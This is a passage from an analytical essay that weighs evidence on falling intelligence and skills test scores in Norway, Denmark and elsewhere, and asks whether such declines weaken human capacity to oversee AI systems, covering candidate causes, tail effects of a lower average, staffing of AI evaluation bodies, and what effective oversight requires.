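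One result goes against the hypothesis. Among 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers tested between 1992 and 2016, the correlations between subtests did not change meaningfully. This is weak evidence about the general population because the group was small and the air force had selected its members for above-average ability. People with high scores already tend to have more uneven abilities, which would leave less room for the correlations to weaken.

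Even if people are specialising, this may not have lowered anyone's scores. In the German-speaking samples where correlations weakened, scores rose. In the study of German pupils, Oberleiter and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation alone should raise each ability, so it cannot explain why figural reasoning fell. They speculate that this skill is less useful in modern life, for instance because fewer people read maps.

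Trends differ between abilities. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect* is a meta-analysis of more than 3,000 score changes among over two million people from 1909 to 2025. It found trends ranging from a loss of 1.1 points a decade to a gain of 3.0, depending on the narrow ability. It also found that failures of measurement invariance substantially influenced the results and limit what anyone can conclude from the trends.

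### If the gains were hollow, the losses may be too

These doubts about falling scores also apply to the earlier rise. Norway's gains up to 1993 came mainly from one type of puzzle and were not a uniform rise in general ability. Several studies in other countries have found that 20th-century gains tended to be smaller on the subtests most closely related to g.

The recent falls are hard to use as a warning under either interpretation of the scores. If changes in scores track the kind of ability that oversight needs, the 20th-century gains count too, and they are much larger than the losses. Danish men born in 2000 scored about 7 points higher than those born in 1940, even after the decline. On that reading, Denmark is better able to oversee complex technology now than when the older men were running its institutions. If changes in scores instead mostly reflect familiarity with particular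 kinds of question, most of the gain was not a gain in ability, and the same is probably true of the losses.

The argument avoids both conclusions only if the gains in scores did not reflect real gains in ability but the losses reflect real losses. Some researchers believe this. They think general intelligence has been declining while specific skills have risen, which Cremieux calls the Woodley effect. If that explained the fall in Norwegian scores, the general factor should account for the fall, but Nordmo and colleagues found that it does not.

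A different reply is that the world has become more complicated, so society now needs the higher level of ability it reached around 1990. This could be true, but the main problem would then be that demands have grown, which would have happened even if scores had stayed level.

The symmetry is a reason for doubt but not proof, because gains and losses can have different causes. In Norway they also occurred in different subtests, as young men got much better at matrices and later got worse at words and arithmetic. Arithmetic ended below its 1957 level, so that skill had no lasting gain to offset the loss. Someone who thinks arithmetic matters more than matrix puzzles could accept that the earlier gains did little for society and still worry about the decline.

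### Losing a specific skill can still matter

A score difference that is "not attributable to g" can still be real, because an intercept can shift when people actually become better or worse at something. Wicherts and Dolan give the example of the general knowledge subtest in the Wechsler test. In Spain and the Netherlands, men score higher on it than women, although the two groups do not differ significantly in the verbal ability that it is supposed to help measure. The men in those samples probably knew more of the facts. That makes the subtest biased as a measure of verbal ability, but the difference is still valid information for someone who wants to measure general knowledge.

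Oversight depends on specific skills, such as the reading and number sense of a caseworker who checks an AI system's decisions. The overall score can understate the loss of such a skill. In the worked example, the total fell by 3.7 points, but vocabulary fell by 9. If the vocabulary drop came from a real loss and not from dated words, 9 points would be the relevant figure for work that depends on reading.

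Premise 3 now depends on whether the specific losses are real, and the two Norwegian subtests differ on this. If conscripts only fail to recognise words that nobody uses any more, they have lost nothing that an overseer needs. Arithmetic is less clear, because young Norwegians are probably worse at calculating by hand, but changes in teaching may have given them a better grasp of mathematical ideas. An auditor with a spreadsheet rarely has to do long division, but people who seldom work with numbers themselves may be slower to suspect that the spreadsheet is wrong.

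This reasoning favours the school and adult skills tests over the intelligence tests. PISA measures reading because governments care about reading, so a fall in reading scores can be bad news even if g has not fallen, and the argument does not need the uncertain inference from a particular skill to general ability. The questions still have to be comparable from one round to the next, and a general loss of effort would be as hard to detect in these tests as in the German study.

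Comparing Norwegian conscripts' scores on individual vocabulary questions could help show whether the test's words have become dated or conscripts know fewer words. If scores fell only on words that have disappeared from newspapers and conversation, the test has aged. If scores also fell on words that are still common, vocabulary has probably shrunk. But according to Helland-Riise and colleagues, answers to individual questions have been available only since 2011, when the army began testing by computer. By then, scores had been falling for almost twenty years.

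## What in the environment could have lowered scores

Premise 4 of the oversight argument is that whatever caused the fall in scores is still at work. The comparison of Norwegian brothers points to a cause in the environment but does not identify it. Hegelund and colleagues list education, nutrition, blood lead, exposure to technology and test-taking behaviour among the proposed explanations for the earlier rise, and most of these could in principle also lower scores if they changed in the opposite direction.

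The cause matters because it determines what people have lost. If schools stopped drilling long division, pupils lost a narrow skill that schools could teach again. If people have lost the habit of reading long texts, or the ability to concentrate, the loss affects most of an overseer's work and is harder to undo.

### Dates as a test

Dates can rule out some explanations for falling scores. According to the magazine Reason, Norwegian conscripts' average score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. The men born in 1989 took the test around 2008, about a year after Apple released the first iPhone, so smartphones came too late to explain almost all of the decline.

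The Danish dates are similar. Jarrett (2008) describes a study by Thomas Teasdale and David Owen in which men tested in the late 1990s scored about 2 points higher than those tested in 1988. By 2003–04, scores had fallen almost to the 1988 level.

| Record | When scores fell | Smartphones common? | AI chatbots available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian conscripts | From the mid-1990s | No | No |
| Finnish conscripts | 1997–2009 | No | No |
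| Danish conscripts | From about 1998 | Only for the youngest cohorts | No |
| US online volunteers | 2006–2018 | From about 2010 | No |
| German pupils, figural reasoning | 2012–2022 | Yes | No |
| PISA reading, OECD average | After 2012 | Yes | Only in the 2025 round |

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport says that the reversal seems to begin around 2010, when smartphones were spreading, and takes the timing as evidence that they lowered scores. That date fits only the later records. Newport relies on the American online survey, which began in 2006 and so could not show an earlier turning point.

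AI use cannot have caused any of the falls in intelligence scores in the table, because the researchers collected their data before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI use may have contributed to the latest fall in PISA reading scores, between 2022 and 2025, but those scores had already been falling for ten years.

The date of a decline is a limited test of what caused it. Childhood influences take years to show up in the scores of 18-year-olds, so the cause of the Norwegian fall was probably present in the 1980s and early 1990s. The later falls may also have a different cause. Smartphones could have lowered German pupils' scores even though they had no part in the Norwegian decline.

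### Calculators and changed teaching

Calculators may have lowered scores by changing what schools teach, an explanation that fits the Norwegian dates. Pupils who use calculators get less practice at arithmetic. If this explanation is right, people who went to school after calculators arrived should do worse at hand calculation but no worse on puzzles that schools do not teach. Norwegian arithmetic scores did fall, while matrix reasoning scores held steady. In Science Norway's *Our IQ is steadily declining*, Rogeberg and Sundet both suggest that young people have less need for skills like arithmetic, though Rogeberg stresses that he is speculating.

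French school tests give some independent support. DEPP, the French education ministry's statistics office, has tested pupils at the end of primary school several times since 1987. Its *Lire, écrire, compter* reports a large drop in calculation scores between 1987 and 1999, among strong and weak pupils alike, and no change from then to 2007. The pupils were about 11, so the 1987 group was born around 1976 and the 1999 group around 1988. Norwegian scores fell across almost the same birth years. Le Monde's *Mathématiques : le niveau des écoliers plonge* (2019) reports a further drop in France between 2007 and 2017.

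Over two decades, Dutch primary pupils got worse at problems such as 56 × 23 and 544 ÷ 34. Fagginger Auer (2016) links the decline to pupils writing down their calculations less often and working in their heads more, which is less accurate. This complicates the popular explanation that scores fell because children can no longer do sums in their heads.

All of this evidence is correlational. We can't tell from a falling national average whether new teaching methods caused the decline or something else that changed in the same years did. DEPP also found that pupils in 2007 made more spelling mistakes than pupils in 1987 on the same dictation, which calculators can't explain.

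Norway's test also changed. According to Wahlkrantz and Melin, the army converted its arithmetic questions to multiple choice in the 1990s, the decade when scores began to fall. Multiple choice allows guessing, so the change should have raised scores unless the army adjusted for it. The real loss of arithmetic skill could therefore be larger than the recorded one.

### Schooling, nutrition and the end of earlier gains

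Changes in arithmetic teaching cannot directly explain why German pupils got worse at figure puzzles, which are not on the curriculum. But causal evidence shows that schooling as a whole also affects the reasoning these puzzles test.

Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Different areas made the change at different times, essentially at random, so researchers could compare young men who had to stay in school longer with those who did not. In a sample of more than 100,000, each extra year of school raised scores on the army's test by an average of 3.7 IQ points, according to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, used a related method to separate the effect of schooling from that of age in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. More schooling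 improved the children's working memory and fluid ability as well as their learned knowledge.

The broadest evidence is a 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob. According to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*, it combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, and found a benefit of about 1 to 5 IQ points for each year of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the results by type of study:

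| Comparison | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Starting school a year earlier | 5.23 |
| An extra year of basic education | 2.06 |
| An extra year of higher education | 1.20 |

The first two estimates come from natural experiments, in which a birthday cut-off or a new law decides who gets more schooling. The third is weaker because it compares people who had the same score on an earlier test but went on to get different amounts of education. Any single score is partly luck, so those who continue studying tend to be more able than their earlier score suggests, and would do better on the next test even without the extra education. Correcting for this shrinks the estimated effect of higher education. Estimates from individual studies also vary, from 1 to 10.8 points a year, according to *Students’ intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*.

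Given these results, longer schooling is a good explanation for much of the 20th-century rise, and for the recent slowdown in countries such as the United States. Once nearly everyone finishes secondary school, extra years come mostly from higher education, where the gain is smallest. Years of education may also have become a poorer guide to ability. *Norwegian study reveals weakening link between education and cognitive ability* (Hedrih, 2023) reports that the two are less closely related among younger Norwegian men.

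Gains from better nutrition may have ended even earlier. *Do you have a prefered explanation for the Flynn effect?*, an online forum discussion, reports that Lynn argued in 1990 that nutrition was the main cause of the rise in scores, and that Flynn later replied that it had probably contributed little since about 1950. Teasdale and Owen ruled out diet as a cause of the fall in Danish scores.

However, when a source of gains runs out, scores should level off, not drop. *IQ Scores Are Falling But, No, We're Not Growing More Stupid* (Jeffries, 2026) reports that Dworak said of the American results that "the line can't go up forever" and called this a ceiling effect, but a ceiling cannot cause a fall. Danish conscripts also were not close to the top of their test's scale. Before 1998, fewer than 10% of them answered more than 85% of the questions correctly.

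This hypothesis can explain a fall only if something else was lowering scores all along, hidden by the improvements in schooling and health. Scores in Norway later fell by about 0.34 points a year, so the hidden influence would have to have lowered them by about that much each year. Among men born in the early 1950s, scores rose by 0.32 points a year, so the improvements would have had to add about 0.66 points a year, twice the observed rise. That is possible, but the harmful influence remains unidentified. The usual candidate is genetic decline, which the comparison of brothers rules out as a main cause.

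### Television and the decline of reading

The best causal evidence that something lowered scores concerns television. In December 1981, Norway ended its public broadcaster's monopoly and let private companies carry commercial satellite channels by cable. The companies wired densely populated areas first. *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (Hernæs, Markussen and Røed, 2019) compares young people in municipalities that got cable at different times. Greater exposure in childhood lowered boys' scores on the army's test and made them less likely to finish upper secondary school. The effect appeared to be strongest for boys from more educated families.

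Markussen described the size of the effect in *«Idiotboksen»*, a 2016 article in the newspaper Dagens Næringsliv. The article was based on an earlier version of the study, which covered people born between 1974 and 1987. Each year of access to cable lowered boys' scores by 0.08 IQ points, or 1.4 points over an 18-year childhood. Access added 10 to 20 minutes of viewing a day, all of it light entertainment, and boys read less. Girls' reading did not change, and neither did their chances of finishing school.

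This explanation fits the Norwegian record. Cable arrived while the affected cohorts were children, and reading less should lower vocabulary scores more than matrix reasoning scores. Between 1980 and 2000, daily reading time among Norwegians aged 16 to 24 fell from 39 minutes to 10.

But cable can account for only a small part of the fall. If 40% of boys had had access for their whole childhood, the national average would have dropped by about 0.6 points (0.40 × 18 × 0.08), a fifth of the recorded decline of 2.9 points. The true contribution must be smaller, because the share of households with access did not pass 40% until around 2004. Markussen also says cable explains part of the decline but far from all of it.

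*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) provides similar evidence from Italy. It examines the spread of Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset network, which in the mid-1980s showed almost nothing but light entertainment and films. By 1990 nearly all Italians could watch it, but in 1985 reception depended partly on whether hills blocked the signal, so researchers could compare places that differed in reception but were otherwise similar.

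Among 1.36 million conscripts born between 1973 and 1978, those from places with a stronger signal had lower general intelligence scores, but the average effect was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was more noticeable at the bottom, where the share of men scoring too low to serve rose by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points from a baseline of 2.4%.

The effects in the OECD's adult skills survey were much larger. For people who were under 10 in 1985, a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with scores lower by about a quarter of a standard deviation in numeracy and a fifth in literacy. These estimates are much less precise because they come from one age group within a sample of 4,598, and the margin of error for literacy includes zero, so the conscript data are a better guide to the likely size of the effect.

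Television does not always lower scores. Durante and colleagues cite an American study which found that its arrival in the 1950s modestly raised children's test results. The effect may depend on the programmes and on what children would otherwise have been doing.

The evidence on reading is weaker for more recent cohorts. The OECD says only that longer screen time and less reading for enjoyment have "coincided" with lower PISA reading scores. Children who find reading hard tend to avoid it, so poor reading skills could be a cause of reading less as well as a result. Countries with the largest falls in reading scores also tended to have the largest falls in mathematics and science, which suggests that something besides reading habits was involved.

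### Phones and screens

Smartphones could displace reading, as cable television did, and also interrupt whatever a person is doing. If smartphones lower scores, the declines should begin in the 2010s, be steepest among teenagers and young adults, and be largest on long texts and tasks that require sustained concentration.

Recent records only partly match this prediction. PISA reading scores fell at the predicted time, and pupils have particular trouble with long texts. The steepest losses in the American online survey were among people aged 18 to 22, whom Newport describes as the heaviest smartphone users. But verbal reasoning scores in that survey barely changed, and American adults' scores on the Wechsler test rose over much the same years, although they had smartphones too.

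The OECD also links digital distraction to weaker science scores, and more than one in four pupils say devices distract their classmates in most or all science lessons. But distraction may not be the cause, because pupils who are already lost or bored may be more likely to pick up a phone.

The Week's *Have we reached 'peak cognition'?* describes a 2017 study by University of Texas researchers that tests part of the mechanism more directly. Volunteers were better at retaining and processing information when their phones were in another room. Turning the phone off or hiding it nearby did not help. This is evidence that having a phone nearby temporarily lowers performance, but it does not show that years of phone use reduce ability.

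The same article quotes the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch, who thinks people's underlying capacity is undamaged but the digital environment stops them from using it fully. If he is right, an organisation could recover much of the loss by changing how its staff work, for example by keeping phones out of the room where they review an AI system's decisions.

### Pollution, illness and the pandemic

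Pollution can harm thinking, but its timing does not match the fall in Nordic scores. The Week describes a 2018 study that matched verbal and mathematics scores from 20,000 people in China with air-quality records. People scored lower where the air was worse, and the damage grew with longer exposure. One of the researchers compared the effect to losing a year of education, which would mean a loss of 1 to 5 IQ points on the estimates above.

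Jeffries points out, however, that in the rich countries where scores fell, the air was often dirtier during the decades when scores rose. Children's exposure to lead also fell during the 20th century, which some people credit for part of the rise in scores, and a further fall in exposure should raise scores or leave them unchanged. Pollutants would explain the reversal only if some newer one had become common by the 1980s.

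The pandemic came too late to explain most of the falls, but it may have affected recent results. The Week cites a 2024 comparison in which people who had recovered from Covid-19 scored the equivalent of about 3 IQ points lower than similar people who had never caught it. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the infection might not have caused the whole gap.

An effect of that size would change how we interpret the American Wechsler results. The latest norms, from after the pandemic, implied a gain of 1.9 points in 16 years. If Covid-19 had lowered the average by 3 points, the gain without it would have been 4.9 points, or about 3 a decade, the normal 20th-century rate. That is an extreme case, because it assumes nearly everyone caught the virus and the loss lasted. But even a much smaller effect could explain part of the slowdown.

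School closures may also have lowered pupils' scores. If a year of schooling raises scores by 1 to 5 points, missing half a year could lower them by 0.5 to 2.5 points. German pupils' figural reasoning scores fell by 1.4 points between 2018 and 2022, which is within that range.

### Effort on tests

Scores can also fall because people try less hard. A general loss of effort should lower scores on every type of question, with the largest effect on tests that have no consequences for the people who take them.

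The falls in Norwegian scores do not fit the pattern expected from declining effort. Conscripts took all three subtests in one session, so if they had stopped trying, their matrix scores should have fallen along with the other two. They could have given up only on the parts they found tedious, but nobody has shown that they did.

The consequences of a military test can discourage effort. Danish men need at least 28 correct answers out of 78 to be eligible for conscription, so a man who wants to avoid service has a reason to do badly. Wahlkrantz and Melin describe a Danish study in which less motivated men generally scored higher, and they take this as a sign that low motivation does not undermine the results. But the study compared different men, and those with good prospects elsewhere may be both more able and less keen on the army. The same men might have scored even higher if they had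 tried harder.

Lower effort is a more plausible explanation for PISA, which doesn't affect pupils' grades, and the rise in hasty reading also suggests it. It fits the American online survey less well, because mental rotation scores rose. However, American adults' scores rose on the Wechsler test, which an examiner gives to one person at a time, making it harder to answer without thinking.

If lower effort explains part of the PISA decline, we can infer little from that part about what today's pupils could do as auditors or officials, when they would be paid to be careful and answerable for mistakes. It would be more worrying if hasty reading had become a habit that they carry into work, but we cannot tell from the test results whether it has or whether pupils just made less effort on the test.

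### Whether the causes are still at work

Causal studies provide evidence that longer schooling raised scores in the past and that entertainment television lowered them slightly. The other explanations rest mainly on coinciding trends. Premise 4 is therefore uncertain, and it also needs a distinction between a cause that persists and one that keeps growing.

Calculators are an example of the first kind. Once every pupil has grown up with them, they can't reduce practice any further. French calculation scores stopped falling for eight years after 1999, and the Norwegian average rose from 99.4 for men born in 1989 to 99.7 for those born in 1991. A change like this lowers a skill once, which matters less to the oversight argument than a continuing decline would. Phone use could be an example of the second kind, since each new cohort may start younger and spend more time on it.

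These causes may also have their most important effects on things that intelligence tests don't measure, such as civic engagement. Italians who could watch Mediaset before the age of 10 were later less interested in politics, by 15 percentage points for each standard deviation of signal strength, and 11 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association. Such people would be less likely to notice or complain when a public body misused an AI system.

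## Whether a lower average reaches the people who oversee AI

Premise 5 of the oversight argument is that the fall in scores reaches the people who oversee AI. A national average can't show whether it does, because most overseers are not typical of the population. Universities, employers and political parties have selected them, sometimes several times over. How much of the national fall reaches a group depends on how it recruits its members, how many it needs and when they were born.

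### Four groups of overseers

The most specialised overseers are AI developers' own safety staff and the outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities. The evaluators are few. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), its staff come from intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies. The leader of its red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, is a 25-year-old American who went to Harvard.

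The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as tiny, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's.

Regulators and legislators write and enforce the rules. The European Union's AI Office had more than 140 staff before its full powers took effect in August 2026. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The EU then added 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. That may still be too few. A report by the non-profit Pour Demain, cited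 in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose AI models.

Parties nominate legislators, and voters elect them, only partly for their reasoning ability, although most members of parliament in rich countries have degrees.

A much larger group checks AI output as part of an ordinary job, including caseworkers, accountants, nurses and programmers. Voters oversee AI indirectly, by choosing legislators and complaining when something goes wrong.

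| Group | How people join | Likely part of the ability distribution | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety staff and outside evaluators | Technical recruitment, often international | Far above average | Very small |
| Regulators and legislators | Qualifications and competition for regulators; party nomination and election for legislators | Mostly above average | Small |
| Professionals who check AI output at work | Qualifications and ordinary hiring | Broad, from around average upwards | Millions |
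| Voters | Age and citizenship | Nearly all of it | Most adults |

The positions in the distribution are inferences from the qualifications these roles require, since employers rarely give IQ tests to the people they hire.

### How a small fall thins the upper tail

A small fall in the average can greatly reduce the number of people with very high scores. Suppose average IQ drops from 100 to 97 and the standard deviation stays at 15. In a country with five million adults, the number scoring above 130 falls by 39%, from about 114,000 to 69,500.

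A fall in the average score removes a larger share of the people above a high threshold than of those above a lower one, because people above a high threshold are concentrated just above it. If everyone's score fell by 3 points, those who had scored between 130 and 133 would drop below 130. On a bell curve, they make up 39% of all the people above 130, while people between 100 and 103 make up only 16% of those above 100.

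| Share of adults scoring above | Average 100, SD 15 | Average 97, SD 15 | Average 97, SD 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 42.1% | 42.6% |
| 115 | 15.9% | 11.5% | 13.0% |
| 130 | 2.28% | 1.39% | 1.96% |
| 145 | 0.135% | 0.069% | 0.135% |

As the last column shows, the result depends heavily on the spread of scores. If the standard deviation widens to 16 while the average falls, the loss above 130 is 14% instead of 39%, and there is no loss above 145, because 145 is three standard deviations above average both before and after the change. If the standard deviation narrows to 14, the share above 130 drops to 0.92%, a loss of 60%. Estimating the change among the most able people therefore requires the spread as well as the average, but most reports of a reverse Flynn effect give only the average.

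These figures also assume that scores follow a bell curve even at the top. Real distributions often deviate from it there, and tests contain few questions hard enough to measure the deviation.

### Enough people for the specialist posts

Even after the 39% fall, the country in the example has 69,500 people above 130, or almost 700 for each post in an institute with 100 technical staff. With so many candidates per post, an employer can keep its standard and search a little harder. Britain has roughly ten times as many adults as the country in the example. The threshold of 130 is arbitrary, and some good evaluators would surely score below it.

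The comparison is less reassuring if few high scorers qualify for the posts. An evaluator may need years of experience in machine learning or biosecurity, a security clearance, and a willingness to earn less than a company would pay. If only one in a thousand people scoring above 130 meets these conditions, the fall cuts the pool from 114 candidates to 70, too few to fill 100 posts.

That is possible in principle, but the number of people with the right training also depends on university places and salaries, which can change much faster than a country's average score. Employers can recruit abroad, as the British institute did for its red team, which makes any one country's scores matter less.

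The known recruitment problems seem to come from money and politics. A CAISI job notice invoked special hiring powers because of a "severe shortage of candidates". But the United States has about 270 million adults, so even with an average IQ of 97, about 3.7 million of them would score above 130. A lack of people who reason well cannot explain a shortage at one small centre, and adult scores are still rising in the better American record.

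Pay is a more plausible reason. Apart from senior leaders, staff at the British institute earn at most £145,000, and The Star reports that many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there. The American centre also employs only US citizens, and none of its six teams was hiring in September 2026, when NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, last updated its recruitment page, *Careers at CAISSI*. The centre has had no permanent director since the last one resigned, a few months after the government hired and fired their predecessor within days. In its 2027 budget plans, NIST proposed raising the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million. That would help the centre's staffing far more than a 3-point rise in the national average.

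For specialist evaluators, then, premise 5 is weak. It would become stronger if falls were concentrated among the most able people.

### Whether the top or the bottom lost more

The result that most directly suggests a loss among the highest scorers comes from Britain. In *IQ decline and Piaget*, Flynn and Shayer (2018) examined tests based on the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of how children's reasoning develops in stages. Children at the concrete stage reason about things they can see or handle, while those at the later formal stage can also reason about abstract possibilities, for example by working out which of several factors caused a result. Flynn and Shayer report "decimation among high scorers" on three of these tests and overall losses on one.

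This is worrying because formal reasoning is close to what an evaluator does. Someone who wants to know why an AI model misbehaved has to vary one condition at a time and rule out other explanations. But a modest shift in scores can sharply reduce the number of people above a high threshold. According to a passage on the same research quoted by Conversable Economist (2019), large losses at the formal level may also come with gains at the level below. In that case the spread has narrowed, and the average may hardly have changed.

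*The Flynn effect for fluid IQ may not generalize to all ages* (Platt, Keyes and colleagues, 2019) reports the opposite pattern in American adolescents: scores rose among the most able and fell among the least able. In PISA, too, weaker pupils account for most of the decade's decline, and the share of top performers in science held steady.

The Danish conscript record is the most informative because Hegelund and colleagues report the spread of scores as well as the average. The standard deviation narrowed from 15.0 for men born in 1940 to 12.2 for those born in 1980, mainly because low scorers gained most. Wahlkrantz and Melin mention as a possible reason that Danish schools concentrate on pupils with lower abilities. The spread kept narrowing after the average began to fall, and the standard deviation was 10.0 for men born in 2000.

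Putting these figures into a bell curve gives the share of men who would score above 130 on the scale set by the 1940 cohort:

| Birth year | Average | Standard deviation | Share above 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 100 | 15.0 | 2.3% |
| 1980 | 108.9 | 12.2 | 4.2% |
| 2000 | About 107 | 10.0 | 1.1% |

On this calculation, the top group shrank by about three-quarters between the 1980 and 2000 cohorts. The lower average explains the smaller part of that drop. If the average had fallen to 107 and the spread had stayed at 12.2, the share would have been 3.0%. The narrower spread explains the rest. It is also why the men born in 2000 include fewer very high scorers than the men born in 1940, even though their average is 7 points higher.

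The calculation is rough and probably exaggerates the change. The figures for 1980 come from a fitted curve. The growing number of medical exemptions removed mostly low scorers, which narrows the spread without affecting the top. The distribution also changed from a bell curve to one with a longer tail of low scores. That can happen when a test has too few hard questions, so the best candidates bunch near the maximum and their scores no longer show how far apart they are. The test has 78 questions and dates from 1957, so this effect could easily hide able people born in 2000. Counting how many men in each cohort scored above a fixed number of correct answers would be a better check than any calculation from averages.

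The Norwegian record can't show whether the top scorers declined, because the army's matrix test measures poorly at the upper end. Scores at the top may have fallen in Britain and Denmark, but the American and PISA results suggest that the weakest scorers lost most.

### How long a fall takes to reach people in charge

A fall in conscripts' scores affects senior posts only after a long delay, as one generation replaces another.

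Norway has the clearest figures. The corrected trends in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* imply that scores rose by about 2.3 points between men born in 1962 and those born in 1975, then fell by about 5.4 points by the 1991 cohort (16 years at 0.34 points a year). Men born in 1991 therefore scored about 3 points below men born in 1962. A report in The Times, which the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Flynn reversal*, similarly puts the 1991 cohort about five points below the 1975 cohort and three below the 1962 cohort.

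The loss relative to 1962 appears only after correcting for missing scores. In the recorded averages, which Reason reports, the two cohorts are almost level. Most of the men with missing scores would have been unlikely candidates for a job at a regulator, so the recorded averages may be the better guide for skilled jobs.

People born in 1962 turned 64 in 2026 and are about to retire. If the corrected figures are right and the young people who replace them that year score like the 1991 cohort, the newcomers score 3 points lower. But only about one person in forty leaves a workforce aged 25 to 64 each year, so the average falls by 0.075 points a year (3 ÷ 40), or less than one point a decade. The average would fall nearly twice as fast around 2040, when the high-scoring 1975 cohort retires and the gap between the people leaving and those joining reaches 5.4 points.

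The most senior posts are now going to people from the birth cohorts with the highest average scores on record. Norwegians born in 1975 turned 51 in 2026, and Danes born in 1980 turned 46, which are typical ages for running an agency or chairing a parliamentary committee. Norwegians born in 1991 will not turn 50 until 2041. The 15-year-olds who took PISA in 2025 will turn 50 around 2059, after more than 30 years in which to learn what they did not know when they took the test.

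Flynn describes a similar split between age groups in the Netherlands, with mild losses among high-school pupils and possible gains among adults. Falling scores among the young raise concerns about the legislators and senior regulators of the 2040s. The forum essay argues that society's capacity had weakened before it came to depend on AI, but given these dates, the Nordic declines cannot explain any weakness at the top of Nordic institutions.

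Technical staff are an exception because they can be young. An evaluator aged 25 in 2026 was born around 2001, so the delay is only a few years. But employers also have the most freedom to hire this group from the upper tail of the distribution or from other countries.

### Ordinary reviewers and voters

Employers of caseworkers, nurses and accountants cannot be as selective, because they need so many people. The effect of a lower average score on these occupations depends on whether they have a fixed number of places or a fixed standard.

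If an occupation took the top-scoring 20% of each cohort, a 3-point fall across the population would lower the average of its recruits by the full 3 points. If it instead kept the old pass mark, recruits would be about as able as before, but only 15% of the cohort would pass and a quarter of the places would stay empty. Real occupations don't recruit strictly by test score, so the effect would be weaker, but the fall should still produce some mixture of less able recruits and unfilled posts, both of which would hurt oversight. For example, a benefits agency without enough caseworkers has nobody to look into a suspicious pattern of rejected claims.

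Wider access to higher education could change reviewers' abilities more than a falling average does. If universities admitted strictly by score and expanded from the top 20% of a cohort to the top 40%, the average graduate's IQ would fall from 121 to 114.5, although nobody in the population had become less able. This is an extreme case, because admission is never so strict and education itself raises scores, but it fits the Norwegian finding that education now predicts ability less well among younger men. An employer who still treats a degree as proof of the same ability as in 1980 may get weaker reviewers, but the country as a whole has lost no ability, and the employer could fix the problem with a better selection test.

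A lower average affects voters most directly, because they are not selected by ability. Even so, the electorate's average score, as measured at age 18, may currently be rising as the oldest voters die and young ones come of age. Danish men born in 1940, who turned 86 in 2026, scored about 7 points lower on the army's test than those born in 2000.

The average score of Danish voters will keep rising until the voters who die are from cohorts that scored as well as the new voters. Hegelund and colleagues' curve shows that men born around 1960 averaged about the same as those born in 2000, so the gains would last into the 2040s if later cohorts stay at the 2000 level. The gains would end sooner in Norway, because scores declined more steeply there.

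A fall in skills among current adults could affect the people who oversee AI before a younger generation replaces them. The American literacy survey suggests such a fall, because low literacy also increased among older adults. If the result is real and not a product of the survey's low response rate, the fall already affects the electorate and workforce.

Premise 5 is therefore most plausible for voters and ordinary reviewers, and in the American figures literacy has fallen more among voters. The share of adults at the lowest literacy levels grew by more than the share at Level 3 or above shrank. Most people who review documents for a living probably come from Level 3 or above, while voters come from every level.

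## Whether higher test scores make better overseers

Premise 6 of the oversight argument is that people with more of the ability the tests measure are better at oversight. Some connection is very likely, since checking a machine's work involves reasoning. But the argument works only if the connection is strong enough that a fall of a few points would noticeably weaken oversight.

### Noticing, judging and acting

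Noticing an AI system's error, judging it and acting against the system's advice require different things. Caseworkers who review an AI system's decisions on benefit claims will notice a wrongly rejected claim only if they stay alert after hundreds of correct decisions and know the rules well enough for the rejection to look odd. Judging the claim takes reasoning, subject knowledge and time. To act, they need the authority to reverse the decision and the willingness to contradict a system that is usually right.

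Intelligence tests come closest to measuring the reasoning involved in judging. They provide much less information about vigilance or subject knowledge, and none about authority.

Overseers correct an error only if they complete all three steps, so the chances multiply. Suppose the caseworkers notice 60% of errors, judge 80% of those correctly and act on 90% of the ones they judge correctly. They correct 43% of all errors (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9). If better reasoning raised the share they judge correctly to 85%, they would correct 46%. If boredom cut the share they notice to 30%, they would correct only 22%.

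Some errors are invisible to any individual, however able. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so even cleverer doctors could not have judged the overall error rate unless someone collected and counted the results.

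An overseer can also fail by rejecting good advice. Overseers therefore need to tell good advice from bad, which is harder than being suspicious of all of it. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with access to the AI model GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

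### How well cognitive tests predict job performance

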